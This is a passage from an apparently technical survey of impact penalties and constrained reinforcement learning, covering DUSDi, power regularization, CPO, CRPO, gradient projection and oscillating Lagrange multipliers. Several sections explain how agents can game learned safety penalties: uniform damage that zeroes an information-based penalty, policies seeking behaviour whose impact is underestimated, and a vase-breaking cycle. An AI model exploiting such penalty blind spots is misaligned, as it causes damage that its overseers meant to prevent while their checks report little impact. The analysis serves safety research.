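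When only some of the agent's influence causes damage, the effect of λ depends on whether training also learns how often to use each skill. Suppose the workshop robot has four skills that end in four different corners, and reaching the fourth corner always breaks a vase, which incurs a penalty of λ. If training learns the frequencies, the best choice is to use the fourth skill e^(−λ) times as often as each of the others. Its share falls smoothly from 25% at λ = 0 to 11% at λ = 1 and 1.6% at λ = 3. If all four skills must get equal practice, as in DIAYN, the fourth skill should keep breaking the vase until λ reaches log 4, about 1.39, and then switch abruptly to copying one of the others.

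DUSDi limits λ because of entanglement. A DUSDi skill is a list of components, one for each state variable, and the objective is

Σ_i [I(S^i; Z^i) − λ I(S^¬i; Z^i)],

where Z^i is the component that should control variable S^i, and S^¬i stands for all the other variables. If controlling S^i always gives the other variables just as much information about Z^i, each term becomes (1 − λ) I(S^i; Z^i), which is the same-quantity case again. Hu and colleagues keep λ below 1 so that the penalty does not overpower the reward, and they used 0.1 in all their experiments.

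Even a penalty weight λ below 1 can be too high for a robot to learn to influence its target. Suppose the robot can sink a nail only by hitting it once with a hammer, and a hit works half the time. The nail can then carry at most half as much information about the robot's choice of skill as the hammer does. For any λ above 0.5, the robot scores best when its choice of nail skill has no effect on the hammer, and therefore none on the nail.

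When people share a space, increasing one person's empowerment can reduce another's. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained assistants in gridworlds, without an impact penalty, to increase a user's empowerment while a bystander was present. In 106 of 110 variations of one layout, the assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment, typically by pushing a box into a hallway. The user would have benefited just as much if the assistant had stepped aside without pushing the box, so at least some of this harm was avoidable.

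Yang and colleagues then rewarded the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In those 106 layouts, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% and did not change significantly in the others, but the user earned less reward. This objective resembles an impact penalty, but it also rewards the assistant for giving the bystander new options, which a penalty would not.

### A penalty that uniform damage can satisfy

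DUSDi's penalty measures how much the other variables reveal about the skill, not how much the skill changes them. Colaço Carr and colleagues give the example of a robot arm beside a cup of coffee. If every skill for moving the gripper knocks over the cup, the spilled coffee gives no information about which skill ran, so the penalty is zero.

The penalty can even discourage careful behavior. Suppose an agent has four equally likely skills, three of which spill the coffee. The state of the cup then carries about 0.56 nats of information about which skill was used, and this information is penalized. Training can remove the penalty by making the three careless skills careful or by making the careful one spill, which requires changing only one skill.

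Colaço Carr and colleagues saw behaviour like this in their gridworlds, where agents using DUSDi skills damaged plants while collecting resources and did not wash after entering the mud. However, Colaço Carr and colleagues designed a competing method, and Hu and colleagues had a different purpose for DUSDi. They wanted skills that are easy to combine in later tasks, and a side effect that never varies does little to prevent that.

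The DUSDi penalty also affects how training behaves, because DUSDi has to learn it. A second set of discriminators guesses each skill component from the variables it should not affect. The reward is

Σ_i [log q_φ^i(z^i | s^i) − λ log q_ψ^i(z^i | s^¬i)].

As in DIAYN, the first discriminator, q_φ, and the policy are trained toward the same objective. The second discriminator, q_ψ, is trained to recognise skills from their side effects, but the policy gets more reward when q_ψ fails. DUSDi therefore contains a min-max problem even when λ is fixed.

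An imperfect discriminator also underestimates the information on average, so the penalty for a new side effect starts small and grows as q_ψ learns to detect it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a subtracted term calls for an upper bound on the information, but they kept the lower bound because upper bounds are complex to compute.

Hu and colleagues did observe oscillation, though they explain it differently. With N variables the reward has 2N terms, and their combined noise makes the estimated value of actions swing. They therefore trained a separate Q-function for each skill component and added these together to update the policy. This made little difference in a simple shooting game with three state variables. It helped considerably in a simulated household and in a game with ten agents and 20 state variables, judging by how accurately the discriminators recognised skills. Giving the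 other methods larger value networks did not produce a similar improvement, which supports noise as the explanation. However, each Q-function still contains a reward and a penalty, so the conflict within each component remains.

### Penalising power in a team

*The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) studies a related penalty. It defines one agent's power over another as the amount of reward it could destroy by acting maliciously for one step. Each agent maximises its task reward minus λ times the power that others have over it. This penalty limits the agent's exposure to other agents' influence, not its own effect on the environment.

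In one two-player game, action X earns the agent 3 but lets the co-player reduce this to 0, while action Y earns a safe 2. With a penalty weight of λ, X is worth 3 − 3λ, so the best action switches abruptly from X to Y as λ rises past 1/3. The measure of power used in the penalty has a gap similar to DUSDi's. It depends only on the difference between the co-player's actions, so if all of them make the agent lose 10 points, the co-player's measured power over the agent is zero.

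Li and Dennis prove that for any λ there is an equilibrium, a set of policies that are each the best response to the others. That does not mean training will find it. They compared two training methods with similar aims:

- PRIM subtracts the power penalty from the reward at every step.
- SBPR does not compute a penalty. With probability λ at each step, it replaces a co-player's action with a harmful one, and the agent learns from the loss.

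Both were tested in a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which a wrong ingredient causes an explosion and a 100,000-point penalty. With λ = 0.0001 and 105 steps per run, SBPR inserts a harmful action in only about one in 95 runs. Most batches of training data therefore contain little information about the danger.

| Training method | Task reward | Power over first agent | Power over second agent |
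|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.7 | 140,000 | 242,000 |
| SBPR | 105.0 | 297,000 | 78,000 |
| PRIM | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

PRIM reduced the reward by a tenth and removed almost all of the risk. SBPR needed a lot of tuning, and depending on the settings, its agents either ignored power entirely or settled on a safe assembly line that was worse than PRIM's solution. Both methods aim at much the same trade-off, so the difference in their results shows how much noise in a penalty can matter.

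PRIM was not stable by default either. Li and Dennis write that both methods "can be slow or unstable" on their own, so they started runs from random states, used a value network instead of playing out every possible future, and trained an adversary to find the most harmful action. When they stopped normalising the adversary's reward, the agents' scores hardly changed but the adversary converged poorly, so a good final score does not show that the penalty was trained well.

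### Safety terms in recent skill discovery

Several 2025 papers add safety to skill discovery on robots using hand-written signals or human preferences instead of an impact penalty. In *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated four-legged robot an extra reward for stable posture. Unwanted thigh contact fell from 4.04% to 0.03% of steps. The skills also became easier to distinguish, with the discriminator's score for heading rising from 0.56 to 0.72. Here the safety term helped the influence objective, perhaps because a robot that stays on its feet can move more consistently.

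The benefit did not extend to other objects. When Cathomen and colleagues added a box, the robot often learned to push the box by crashing into it. The posture reward depends on the robot's body, so it does not directly account for damage to the box.

They also varied the balance between terms during training by periodically sampling new weights and giving them to the policy as an input, so one policy learned many trade-offs. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, did something similar with a weight α on a reward learned from human preferences. A higher α generally gives skills that fit the preferences better but are less varied. In their basic method, α is 0 at first and then jumps to a constant. The delay resembles the rising λ in the SafeLife experiments, but they use it because the agent's behaviour early in training is too limited for comparisons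 between runs to be informative.

Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, trained a real four-legged robot to walk in many ways without falling. They used two learned multipliers, one for safety and one for following the chosen skill, each limited to between 0 and 1. The safety multiplier blends the terms, so at 1 the policy update depends only on safety. They report that this version was more stable in practice than the standard Lagrangian.

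### A penalty computed from the agent's own representation

An impact penalty requires a description of the state, and an influence-seeking agent already learns one. Reusing that description for the penalty could cause a problem unrelated to λ. This is an inference from Bastankhah and colleagues' definitions, not an experimental result.

In their theory, the backward representation ψ represents two states identically exactly when both give the same evidence about which skill ran. Suppose a robot has two equally likely skills, and the penalty has stopped both from ever breaking a nearby vase. A draught occasionally knocks the vase over and breaks it, equally often under both skills. A broken vase then gives no information about which skill ran, so ψ doesn't encode whether the vase is broken. If the designer computes the penalty as the distance between ψ(s₀) and ψ(s_T), breaking the vase no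 longer increases the penalty.

Breaking it would also now be useful, because a skill that breaks the vase is easy to tell apart from one that does not. Training could then go in a circle:

1. One skill starts to break the vase and earns more influence reward.
2. The vase now helps to predict the skill, so ψ represents it again.
3. The penalty returns, and the skill stops breaking the vase.
4. The vase stops predicting the skill, and ψ can drop it once more.

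If nothing ever breaks the vase, the outcome is harder to predict. The network has no examples of broken vases, so it may or may not represent them differently from intact ones.

Bastankhah and colleagues prove a result that seems to rule this out, but it assumes the agent has a full set of skills, some of which an impact penalty is meant to remove. The result applies to deterministic environments where any two outcomes are reachable from some common starting point. If the agent has skills that reach every such outcome, a version of ψ trained on outcomes a fixed number of steps ahead distinguishes all states that differ in anything relevant to control. A designer can avoid the problem by computing the penalty from the original state variables, as Colaço Carr and colleagues do, or from a separate frozen network.

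### How impact penalties differ from ordinary safety costs

Most research on the stability of constrained training uses safety costs like the one in Grillotti and colleagues' robot experiments. The designer specifies which states are safe, and the training program can check at every step whether the robot is in one. The same posture has the same cost throughout training. Impact penalties often lack these properties, which limits how far results from safe reinforcement learning apply to them.

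In ordinary safe reinforcement learning, the agent learns to predict future costs and corrects its predictions using the true costs it observes in each run. With AUP, DUSDi and PRIM, the penalty itself depends on learned estimates. A policy can lower its measured impact by finding behaviour whose impact is underestimated, and the environment provides no signal to correct the error. Keeping J_C below the budget is therefore weaker evidence that the agent is causing little disturbance.

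A multiplier also adjusts in the same way whether the learned penalty has changed or the actual impact has. Convergence proofs that assume a fixed cost function do not cover a penalty that changes during training.

Many impact penalties also depend on a baseline. PRIM gets its baseline by resetting a simulator and trying a different action, which is impossible on a physical robot without a learned model. A benchmark cost does not need a baseline, so experiments that use one cannot show how baseline errors affect training.

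Finally, impact penalties often arrive late. In FourRooms, a VIC skill could run for 40 steps before the agent learned how much it had changed. Delay already contributes to swings in learned multipliers under ordinary costs, so a later penalty is likely to make the swings worse. A multiplier step size that works on a safety benchmark may therefore be too large for an impact penalty.

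## Fixed penalty weights and conflicting gradients

Fixing the penalty weight λ prevents the instability caused by λ oscillating. But in many problems, no fixed λ makes training end with the cost at its budget. The shape of the trade-off between reward and cost causes this, so it affects impact penalties as well as ordinary safety costs. However, the supporting experiments all used ordinary costs or multi-task benchmarks.

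### What a fixed weight can reach

With the linear gain in the one-variable example, the best x jumps from 2 to 0 as λ passes 1, where every choice ties. With the curved gain, the agent maximises

2x − x²/2 − λx.

The slope of this expression is 2 − x − λ, so the best choice is x = 2 − λ. As λ rises from 0 to 2, the best x falls smoothly from 2 to 0, and λ = 1 gives the budgeted value, x = 1. Gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1 removes a tenth of the remaining distance to the best x at each step and doesn't oscillate.

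The designer has to choose λ more precisely when the gain has less curvature. Suppose the gain is (1 + c)x − cx²/2, which is the curved gain at c = 1 and approaches the linear gain as c falls to 0. The best choice is then x = 1 + (1 − λ)/c, provided this is between 0 and 2. At c = 1, an error of 0.05 in λ moves x by 0.05. At c = 0.1, the same error moves x by 0.5, which is half the budget, so the designer needs more trial runs to find λ. Each run also takes ten times as long, because each step removes only a hundredth of the remaining distance to the best x.

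If the gain gets steeper as x grows, a fixed weight never leads to x = 1. With a gain of x², for instance, the agent prefers x = 2 for λ below 2 and x = 0 for λ above 2. But the budget limits only the average value of x, so the agent could do better than x = 1 by choosing 0 half the time and 2 half the time. Its average gain would then be 2, compared with 1 for choosing x = 1 every time.

### Why the best policy may be random

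The same thing happens in any constrained Markov decision process. A policy's occupation measure is the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting slightly less. J_R and J_C are weighted sums of these shares. For any two policies, a third has the average of their occupation measures, so its reward and cost are also the averages of theirs. The achievable pairs of reward and cost therefore form a convex set, one with no dents or holes.

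Suppose the workshop robot has three deterministic policies and a budget of two disturbed objects per run:

| Policy | Reward | Objects disturbed | Score with weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Work carefully | 6 | 1 | 6 − λ |
| Work fast | 10 | 3 | 10 − 3λ |

Working fast scores best for λ below 2, working carefully for λ between 2 and 6, and standing still above 6. The best policy within the budget is a mixture that works carefully in half its runs and fast in the other half, which earns 8 and disturbs two objects on average. At λ = 2 this mixture scores 4, but so do working fast, working carefully, and every other mixture of the two, so training could end at any of them.

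A designer who wants predictable behaviour might prefer a fourth policy that always earns 7 and always disturbs two objects. No value of λ gives this policy the highest score either. At λ = 2 it scores 3 while its rivals score 4, and at any other value one of them beats it by a wider margin.

This is a general difference between the two kinds of problem. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, note that the best policy under a constraint is in general random. With a fixed λ, though, the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which always has a deterministic policy among its best. (Adding a bonus for random actions makes the best policy at each λ unique, at the price of slightly changing the problem.)

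### Zero duality gap

A well-known theorem seems to contradict this. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, define a dual function, written D(λ) here, as the best score any policy can get at a given λ:

D(λ) = max over policies of J_R − λ(J_C − d).

D(λ) is never below P*, the highest reward available within the budget, because a policy that respects the budget loses nothing from the second term. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest value of D and P*. Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly within the budget. Their proof uses the convexity of the set of occupation measures. Because the agent can mix policies, the best achievable reward is a concave function of the budget, which rules out a gap.

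For the workshop robot, D(λ) is the largest of 2λ, 6 + λ and 10 − λ. Its lowest value is 8, at λ = 2, and 8 is also the best reward within the budget. So the theorem gives the best reward and the right λ, but not the policy, because at λ = 2 working carefully, working fast and all mixtures of the two tie.

The theorem covers every possible policy, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues extend it to networks that can match any policy to within a small error, and show that the gap is at most proportional to that error. They acknowledge that most policy networks don't qualify, because these networks output only the mean and perhaps the variance of the action. Such a network can't, for example, represent a policy that sends a robot either far left or far right with equal probability and never straight ahead.

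They also tested the result in a gridworld with two bridges, where the agent had to avoid the shorter, unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they found the best policy exactly for each λ, the gap effectively vanished. When they took a single policy-gradient step for each λ instead, the gap shrank more slowly. Forcing the agent to treat larger blocks of squares as one state widened the gap, and with the largest blocks the agent could not learn a successful policy.

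### A problem that no weight solves

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by the same four researchers, gives a counterexample to the idea that finding the right λ is enough. An agent moves between three places. From the centre it must go to the left or right room, and from either room it can stay or return to the centre. It must spend at least a third of its time in each room and as much of the rest as possible in the centre. The solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability, so that the agent spends exactly a third of its time in each place.

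With fixed weights, the agent earns 1 per step in the centre, λ₁ in the left room and λ₂ in the right room. The possible outcomes are:

- If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the centre as often as it can, which is half the time.
- If the larger weight is above 1, the agent stays in that room forever.
- If both weights equal 1, every step earns the same wherever the agent is, so every policy ties.

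The duality gap is zero and the correct weights are λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, but knowing these weights gives no information about what the robot should do. The same thing happens with the linear gain at λ = 1, but this is a problem that a real patrol robot might face.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by making λ an extra input to the policy. They train the policy to do well at every λ, then keep updating λ while the agent is in use. If the agent has neglected a room, that room's weight rises until the policy sends the agent there. They prove that, in the long run, the agent meets its requirements with probability one and that its reward is close to optimal, with a shortfall proportional to the step size for λ. The proof assumes that training finds a best policy for every λ. In a harder test with four regions and separate time requirements, all 100 runs met the requirements.

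The agent does not follow the optimal policy at any single moment. It switches between policies that each break a requirement, and it meets all the requirements only on average. Ordinary primal-dual training also switched between policies in the three-place problem, but with a long delay. One multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, and the policy changed in response at about 390,000. Stopping training at either point would have left a policy that ignored one of the rooms.

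Whether switching is acceptable under an impact constraint depends on whether the damage can be undone. An agent that scatters papers on some days can tidy up on others, but one that breaks a vase can't make up for it later. A different form of state augmentation may suit irreversible damage better, because it lets the agent observe how much of its budget it has already used. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) compares two versions of this approach. The earlier version, by Sootla and colleagues, gives a reward of minus infinity once the budget is gone, to prevent any violation. The newer version applies a bounded penalty as the total worsens, which allows proofs of limits on both lost reward and total violation.

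### Penalties that start at the budget

The fixed-weight formula has no d in it, so it charges the first disturbed object as much as the last. An exact penalty charges only for the excess:

J_R − κ max(0, J_C − d).

The fixed penalty weight has a new symbol, κ, because it applies only above the budget. With the linear gain, the score is x up to the budget and x − κ(x − 1) beyond it. For any κ above 1, the score rises until x = 1 and then falls, so the best choice is exactly on the budget. In the workshop, any κ above 2 makes the half-and-half mixture the single best policy. The tie disappears because the penalty depends on the average over all runs, not on each run separately.

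The penalty is exact only if κ is larger than the optimal multiplier, which the designer doesn't know in advance. In *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2023) discuss P3O, a method that uses this penalty, and point out that a larger κ also magnifies errors in the estimated cost.

A large κ causes large oscillations even without estimation errors. With the linear gain and a step size of 0.1, x rises by 0.1 per step while it is within the budget. At κ = 2, it falls by 0.1 per step above the budget, so it eventually alternates between, say, 0.95 and 1.05. At κ = 10, it falls by 0.9, so it drops from 1.05 to 0.15, climbs back over nine steps and drops again. The best point is the same in both cases, but only the run with κ = 2 stays near it.

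Smoother penalties avoid the abrupt change at the budget, but their optimum is not exactly at the budget. With a penalty of (σ/2)(x − 1)² for exceeding it, the best choice is x = 1 + 1/σ, which is over budget for every finite σ. A logarithmic barrier, (1/t) log(1 − x), puts the best choice under budget, at x = 1 − 1/t. Dai and colleagues add that a barrier needs a policy that starts within the budget and stays there throughout training, which is hard to ensure in practice.

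A learned multiplier would also become an exact penalty if it could respond instantly. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider a multiplier limited to the range from 0 to some maximum. For a fixed policy, the value that minimises the Lagrangian is 0 when the cost is under budget and the maximum when the cost is over budget. Substituting this value into the Lagrangian gives the exact penalty, with κ equal to the maximum.

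### When the gradients point in opposite directions

So far the question has been where the best policy lies. Training also has to get there, and each step combines two gradients that may oppose each other. Let h = −g_C be the direction that lowers cost fastest. The angle θ between g_R and h satisfies

cos θ = (g_R · h) / (|g_R| |h|).

If θ is below 90°, a small step along either gradient improves both terms. If it is above 90°, the gradients conflict, and a small step along the reward gradient also raises cost.

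When the gradients conflict, a step can still improve both terms, but only for a limited range of λ. The step g_R + λh improves both only if the ratio λ|h|/|g_R| lies between |cos θ| and 1/|cos θ|. At 135°, the ratio can be anywhere from 0.71 to 1.41. At 170°, it has to be between 0.985 and 1.015, so a fixed λ will almost always improve one term and worsen the other.

The lengths of the gradients matter as much as the angle between them. Multiplying every reward by 10 makes g_R ten times longer, so the same λ has a tenth of its former effect. The lengths also change during training. An influence-seeking agent probably starts with a short g_R, because its skills all look alike and the discriminator is barely more accurate than chance, while its penalty may already be at full strength. A λ that would suit later training could stop the agent from learning any skills at this stage.

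*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) introduced a popular way to remove conflicts, called PCGrad. When two gradients conflict, it takes out of each one the part that opposes the other:

g_R⁺ = g_R − (g_R · h / |h|²) h

h⁺ = h − (g_R · h / |g_R|²) g_R.

For example, let g_R = (4, 0) and h = (−1, 1). Their dot product is −4 and the angle between them is 135°. The first formula gives g_R⁺ = (4, 0) + 2(−1, 1) = (2, 2), and the second gives h⁺ = (−1, 1) + ¼(4, 0) = (0, 1). The table shows the effect of a small step in each direction, per unit of step size.

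| Direction | Change in reward | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average of g_R and h: (1.5, 0.5) | +6 | +1 |
| g_R⁺ alone: (2, 2) | +8 | 0 |
| Average of g_R⁺ and h⁺: (1, 1.5) | +4 | −0.5 |

The plain average raises cost because g_R is nearly three times as long as h. Projecting both gradients raises reward less but also lowers cost. The sum of the projected gradients, (2, 3), equals 1.25g_R + 3h, which is a weighted sum with λ = 2.4. So the projection amounts to choosing a new λ at every step, based on the current gradients.

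Both projected gradients shrink to zero as the angle approaches 180°, as happens when influence and impact are the same quantity. In the one-variable example, the gradients point in opposite directions everywhere between 0 and 2, so an agent that starts at x = 0.3 or x = 1.7 stays there. According to *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), PCGrad with two convex losses is guaranteed to converge to a point where no direction improves both losses. There can be many such points, and PCGrad does not use the budget to choose among them.

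### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues' constrained policy optimization (CPO) takes the step with the highest predicted reward that keeps the predicted cost within the budget. It predicts both from the reward and cost advantages of the current policy's actions. These predictions should be reliable within a trust region, the set of policies whose average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current policy is at most δ.

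In the one-variable example, let the trust region allow x to change by at most 0.3. From x = 0.8, the agent moves to exactly 1.0, even though the reward gradient points toward higher x and the trust region extends to 1.1. From x = 1.5, it can't reach the budget in one step, so it first moves to 1.2, a step that only reduces cost, and then to 1.0. It stays there whether the gain is linear or curved, while no fixed weight achieves this with the linear gain.

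With real policies, the predictions are imperfect. The exact change in a policy's return is its average advantage over the states that the new policy will visit, divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. The algorithm has data only from the current policy, so it uses the states that the current policy visits. Achiam and colleagues bound the resulting error and prove that, if the current policy and some policy in the trust region satisfy the predicted limit, the next policy's cost is at most

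d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²,

where ε_C is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state.

This worst-case bound is often loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 0.1, it allows the policy to exceed its budget by 140. If each timestep costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can't be more than 100, so the bound adds no information. At γ = 0.9, the same settings allow an excess of about 1.3 out of a maximum of 10, which is more useful. Achiam and colleagues derived an update with a stronger guarantee, but its steps would have been too small to be practical.

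Practical versions usually approximate further by treating reward and cost as linear in the network's parameters and the divergence as quadratic, as *TRC* (2023) describes. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the predicted functions have the correct value and gradient at the current policy, so they are accurate for very small steps.

Each CPO update takes a lot of computation because it has to account for how every parameter affects the policy's action probabilities, then search for an acceptable step length. CPO also doesn't always satisfy the constraint. When Dai and colleagues tested it on eight simulated robot tasks, its average cost stayed within the limit in all four running and circling tasks. In the other four, which involved reaching goals or pressing buttons, average costs ranged from 52 to 155 against a limit of 25. The comparison comes from the developers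 of a competing method, and some of the uncertainties were large, but the overruns are too big for the small-step guarantee to be very reassuring.

### Switching between reward and cost

Constraint-rectified policy optimization (*CRPO*; Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) formalised the simple switching rule, and uses neither multipliers nor constrained steps. It takes a reward step whenever the estimated cost is at most d plus a small tolerance, and adds the current policy to a list each time. At the end it outputs a policy chosen at random from the list.

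In the one-variable example, with steps of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.05, x climbs from 0 to 1.0, then alternates between 1.1 and 1.0. The algorithm lists only the policies at or below 1.05, so after a long run it will almost certainly output x = 1.0, although the last policy could be at 1.0 or 1.1.

Xu and colleagues prove that after T updates, both the lost reward and the excess cost are at most proportional to 1/√T, so halving these bounds takes four times as many updates. The theorem holds from any starting policy, including one over budget. It applies to finite problems where the agent stores a separate number for each pair of state and action. Each update needs an accurate estimate of the policy's values, which takes up to about T steps.

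The result extends to a neural network with one trained layer, but with an added error that shrinks with the eighth root of the layer's width. Halving this error takes a layer 256 times as wide, so the error shrinks too slowly to explain why the method works with networks of ordinary size.

Xu and colleagues compared CRPO with a learned multiplier on two classic control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed arm, each with two cost limits. CRPO kept the costs almost exactly at their limits. The multiplier version eventually met the limits, but it tended to enforce them too strongly or too weakly along the way and earned less reward, even though the researchers had tuned its step size. They attribute the difference to delay, because the multiplier takes time to decline once the cost is acceptable, while CRPO can return to increasing reward at the next step.

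The tolerance needed little tuning in these tests. Tuning might be harder with an impact penalty, because CRPO switches between improving reward and reducing cost based only on whether the estimated cost is above a threshold. If a learned penalty slightly underestimates impact near the budget, CRPO optimizes only the reward, whereas a weighted sum would still penalize the impact to some degree.

### Projecting gradients near the budget

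When g_R and h conflict, alternating between them can be inefficient because each reward step partly undoes the last cost step. Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore put a band around the budget. When cost is above the band, their algorithm only lowers cost, and when cost is below it, the algorithm only raises reward. Inside the band, it does both by averaging g_R and h if the angle between them is at most 90°, and the projected gradients g_R⁺ and h⁺ otherwise.

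The width of the band affects where training settles. On a simulated walking task, the cost settled at the edge of a fixed band extending 20 above and below the limit. When Gu and colleagues gradually narrowed the band to zero, the cost converged to the limit and the reward stayed high. This fits the one-variable example, in which projected gradients stop wherever the two gradients directly oppose each other, so the band has to close for the limit to determine the result.

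Their method earned more reward than CRPO and controlled cost better on two tasks from a benchmark they designed. In the walking task, the cost was the robot's energy use, which is even further from environmental impact than an ordinary safety cost. On a standard speed-limit task with a hopping robot, the method stayed within the limit, while a learned multiplier and another recent method had difficulty doing so. It also did better than a version that projected only one of the two gradients.

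The theory is weaker than the experiments. Gu and colleagues state that their method guarantees steady improvement and convergence to the optimum. But their proof takes g_R + h as the gradient of performance, which makes performance J_R − J_C. The steady improvement is therefore in a weighted sum with λ = 1, which does not include the budget. They also argue that projection is better because it gives a longer combined gradient, but it doesn't always give a longer one. If h in the example above were (−0.1, 0.1), the projected average would have a length of 1.45, compared with 1.95 for the plain average.

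Noise is also a problem for these methods because the projection calculates its weights from the same sampled gradients it combines. Errors in the weights and gradients are therefore correlated and can bias the step. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this can prevent convergence, and recommend training the value estimates for longer before each policy update.

### The case for a plain weighted sum

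Research on multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once, gives some reason to doubt that gradient projection is worth using. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) compared PCGrad and several similar methods with simply adding up the tasks' losses, on image classification problems with two and 40 tasks and on a reinforcement learning benchmark. None of the specialised methods consistently beat the plain sum when it was combined with the usual techniques for preventing overfitting and stabilising training.

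They suspect that earlier studies underestimated the plain sum by leaving out these techniques or by ignoring variation between runs. Their analysis suggests that the specialised methods help partly by reducing overfitting, which techniques that need less computation can also do. In a separate review, Xin and colleagues found that tuning the sum's weights was enough to match the specialised methods.

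The plain sum also takes less computation, because it needs one gradient calculation per update however many tasks there are, while the alternatives generally need one per task. With a single reward and a single cost, this cuts the gradient computation by at most about half. In their reinforcement learning experiments, Kurin and colleagues also put the tasks' rewards on the same scale, which removes one common reason for a single task to dominate.

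These results are a good reason to compare any projection method with a well-tuned weighted sum on normalised rewards and costs. They are less informative about whether a weighted sum can keep an agent within an impact budget. In multi-task learning the goal is to do well on every task, and a network with enough capacity may be able to. An agent that gains influence only by disturbing things faces a real trade-off, and the designer wants a particular point on it. Tuning λ can reach that point if the trade-off is curved there, but if it is straight, as with the linear gain, tuning λ can only make the point tie with the others on the straight section.

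## Why a learned penalty weight and the policy chase each other

With a learned multiplier, the designer does not need to search for the right λ, but training becomes a feedback loop. The policy adapts to the current λ, while λ is always adjusted after a slight delay, based on the policy's recent behavior.

Suppose the workshop robot may disturb two objects per run and λ starts at 0. The robot first learns to handle as many objects as it can, and soon it disturbs five per run. λ starts to climb, but it is still too low to change the robot's behavior for a while. Eventually the penalty outweighs the reward, and the robot starts to disturb fewer objects. λ keeps rising until the robot is back down to two, so it is at its highest at that point. The robot therefore keeps cutting back until it disturbs almost nothing and achieves very little. λ falls while the robot is below two, and by the time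 the robot starts to disturb more objects again, λ is too low to stop it at two.

*Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* (2021) reports the same cycle when the optimiser adjusts a piece of text instead of a policy.

The theory of this cycle comes from general optimisation, and the experiments that show it use ordinary safety costs, not impact penalties.

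### The linear gain spirals outwards

With the linear gain in the one-variable example, the Lagrangian is x − λ(x − 1) and the solution is x = 1, λ = 1. Let u = x − 1 be the excess impact and v = λ − 1 the error in the multiplier. The Lagrangian is then 1 − uv. If both step sizes are η and both updates use the old values, one step of training is

u ← u − ηv

v ← v + ηu.

Squaring the two new values and adding them makes the cross terms cancel:

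new u² + new v² = (1 + η²)(u² + v²).

The distance from the solution therefore grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) at every step, from any starting point except the solution itself. Each step also turns the point (u, v) around the solution by an angle of arctan η. At η = 0.1 this is 5.7 degrees, so a full turn takes about 63 steps and widens the circle by about 37%. Here is one turn from x = 1.5:

| Step | x | λ | Position in the cycle |
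|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 | Over budget, λ about to rise |
| 16 | 0.99 | 1.54 | Back at the budget, λ near its peak |
| 32 | 0.41 | 0.97 | Far under budget, λ about right |
| 47 | 0.98 | 0.37 | Back at the budget, λ near its lowest |
| 63 | 1.68 | 1.00 | Further over budget than at the start |

During the third turn, x reaches 0, and the limits on x and λ stop the growth. After that, x keeps moving back and forth between 0 and 2.

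Smaller steps slow the widening but don't stop it. At η = 0.01, each turn takes 628 steps and widens the circle by 3%. Using different step sizes for the two updates doesn't stop it either. If the policy's step is α and the multiplier's is η, the quantity ηu² + αv² still grows by a factor of 1 + αη per step.

The growth comes from taking finite steps. Each step follows a tangent to the circle, so it ends outside the circle. Chavdarova, Jordan and Zampetakis (2021), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Saddle-Point Optimizers via High-Resolution Differential Equations*, point out that with infinitely small steps the method would circle forever at a constant distance. They warn that the usual continuous-time equation is misleading because several methods that do converge lead to the same equation.

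A function like uv is bilinear, which means it is linear in each variable when the other stays fixed. Gradient descent-ascent moves one variable downhill and the other uphill. Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, proved that on such functions it diverges from any nonzero start, and Anagnostides and Penna (2020), in *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games*, note that this is true for every step size. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization*, restate a theorem that, with many variables on each side, the divergence is at least as fast as the most strongly coupled pair of directions would suggest.

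Much of this work aims to explain why generative adversarial networks are hard to train. In these, one network produces fake data and another tries to detect it. Daskalakis and colleagues gave such a pair a very easy task, learning the average of a set of points, and limited the size of the detector's weights. Training went round a fixed loop at every step size they tried. Momentum, an extra penalty on the detector's gradients and several detector updates per generator update all made the loop narrower, but none removed it. (An "optimistic" update, which also uses the previous gradient, did settle.)

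Bilinear problems are relevant to reinforcement learning because J_R and J_C are weighted sums of a policy's occupation measure, which makes the Lagrangian of every constrained Markov decision process bilinear in the occupation measure and λ. However, training adjusts a network's parameters rather than the occupation measure directly, and the mapping from parameters to behaviour can add curvature that helps or hurts stability.

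### Taking turns stops the growth

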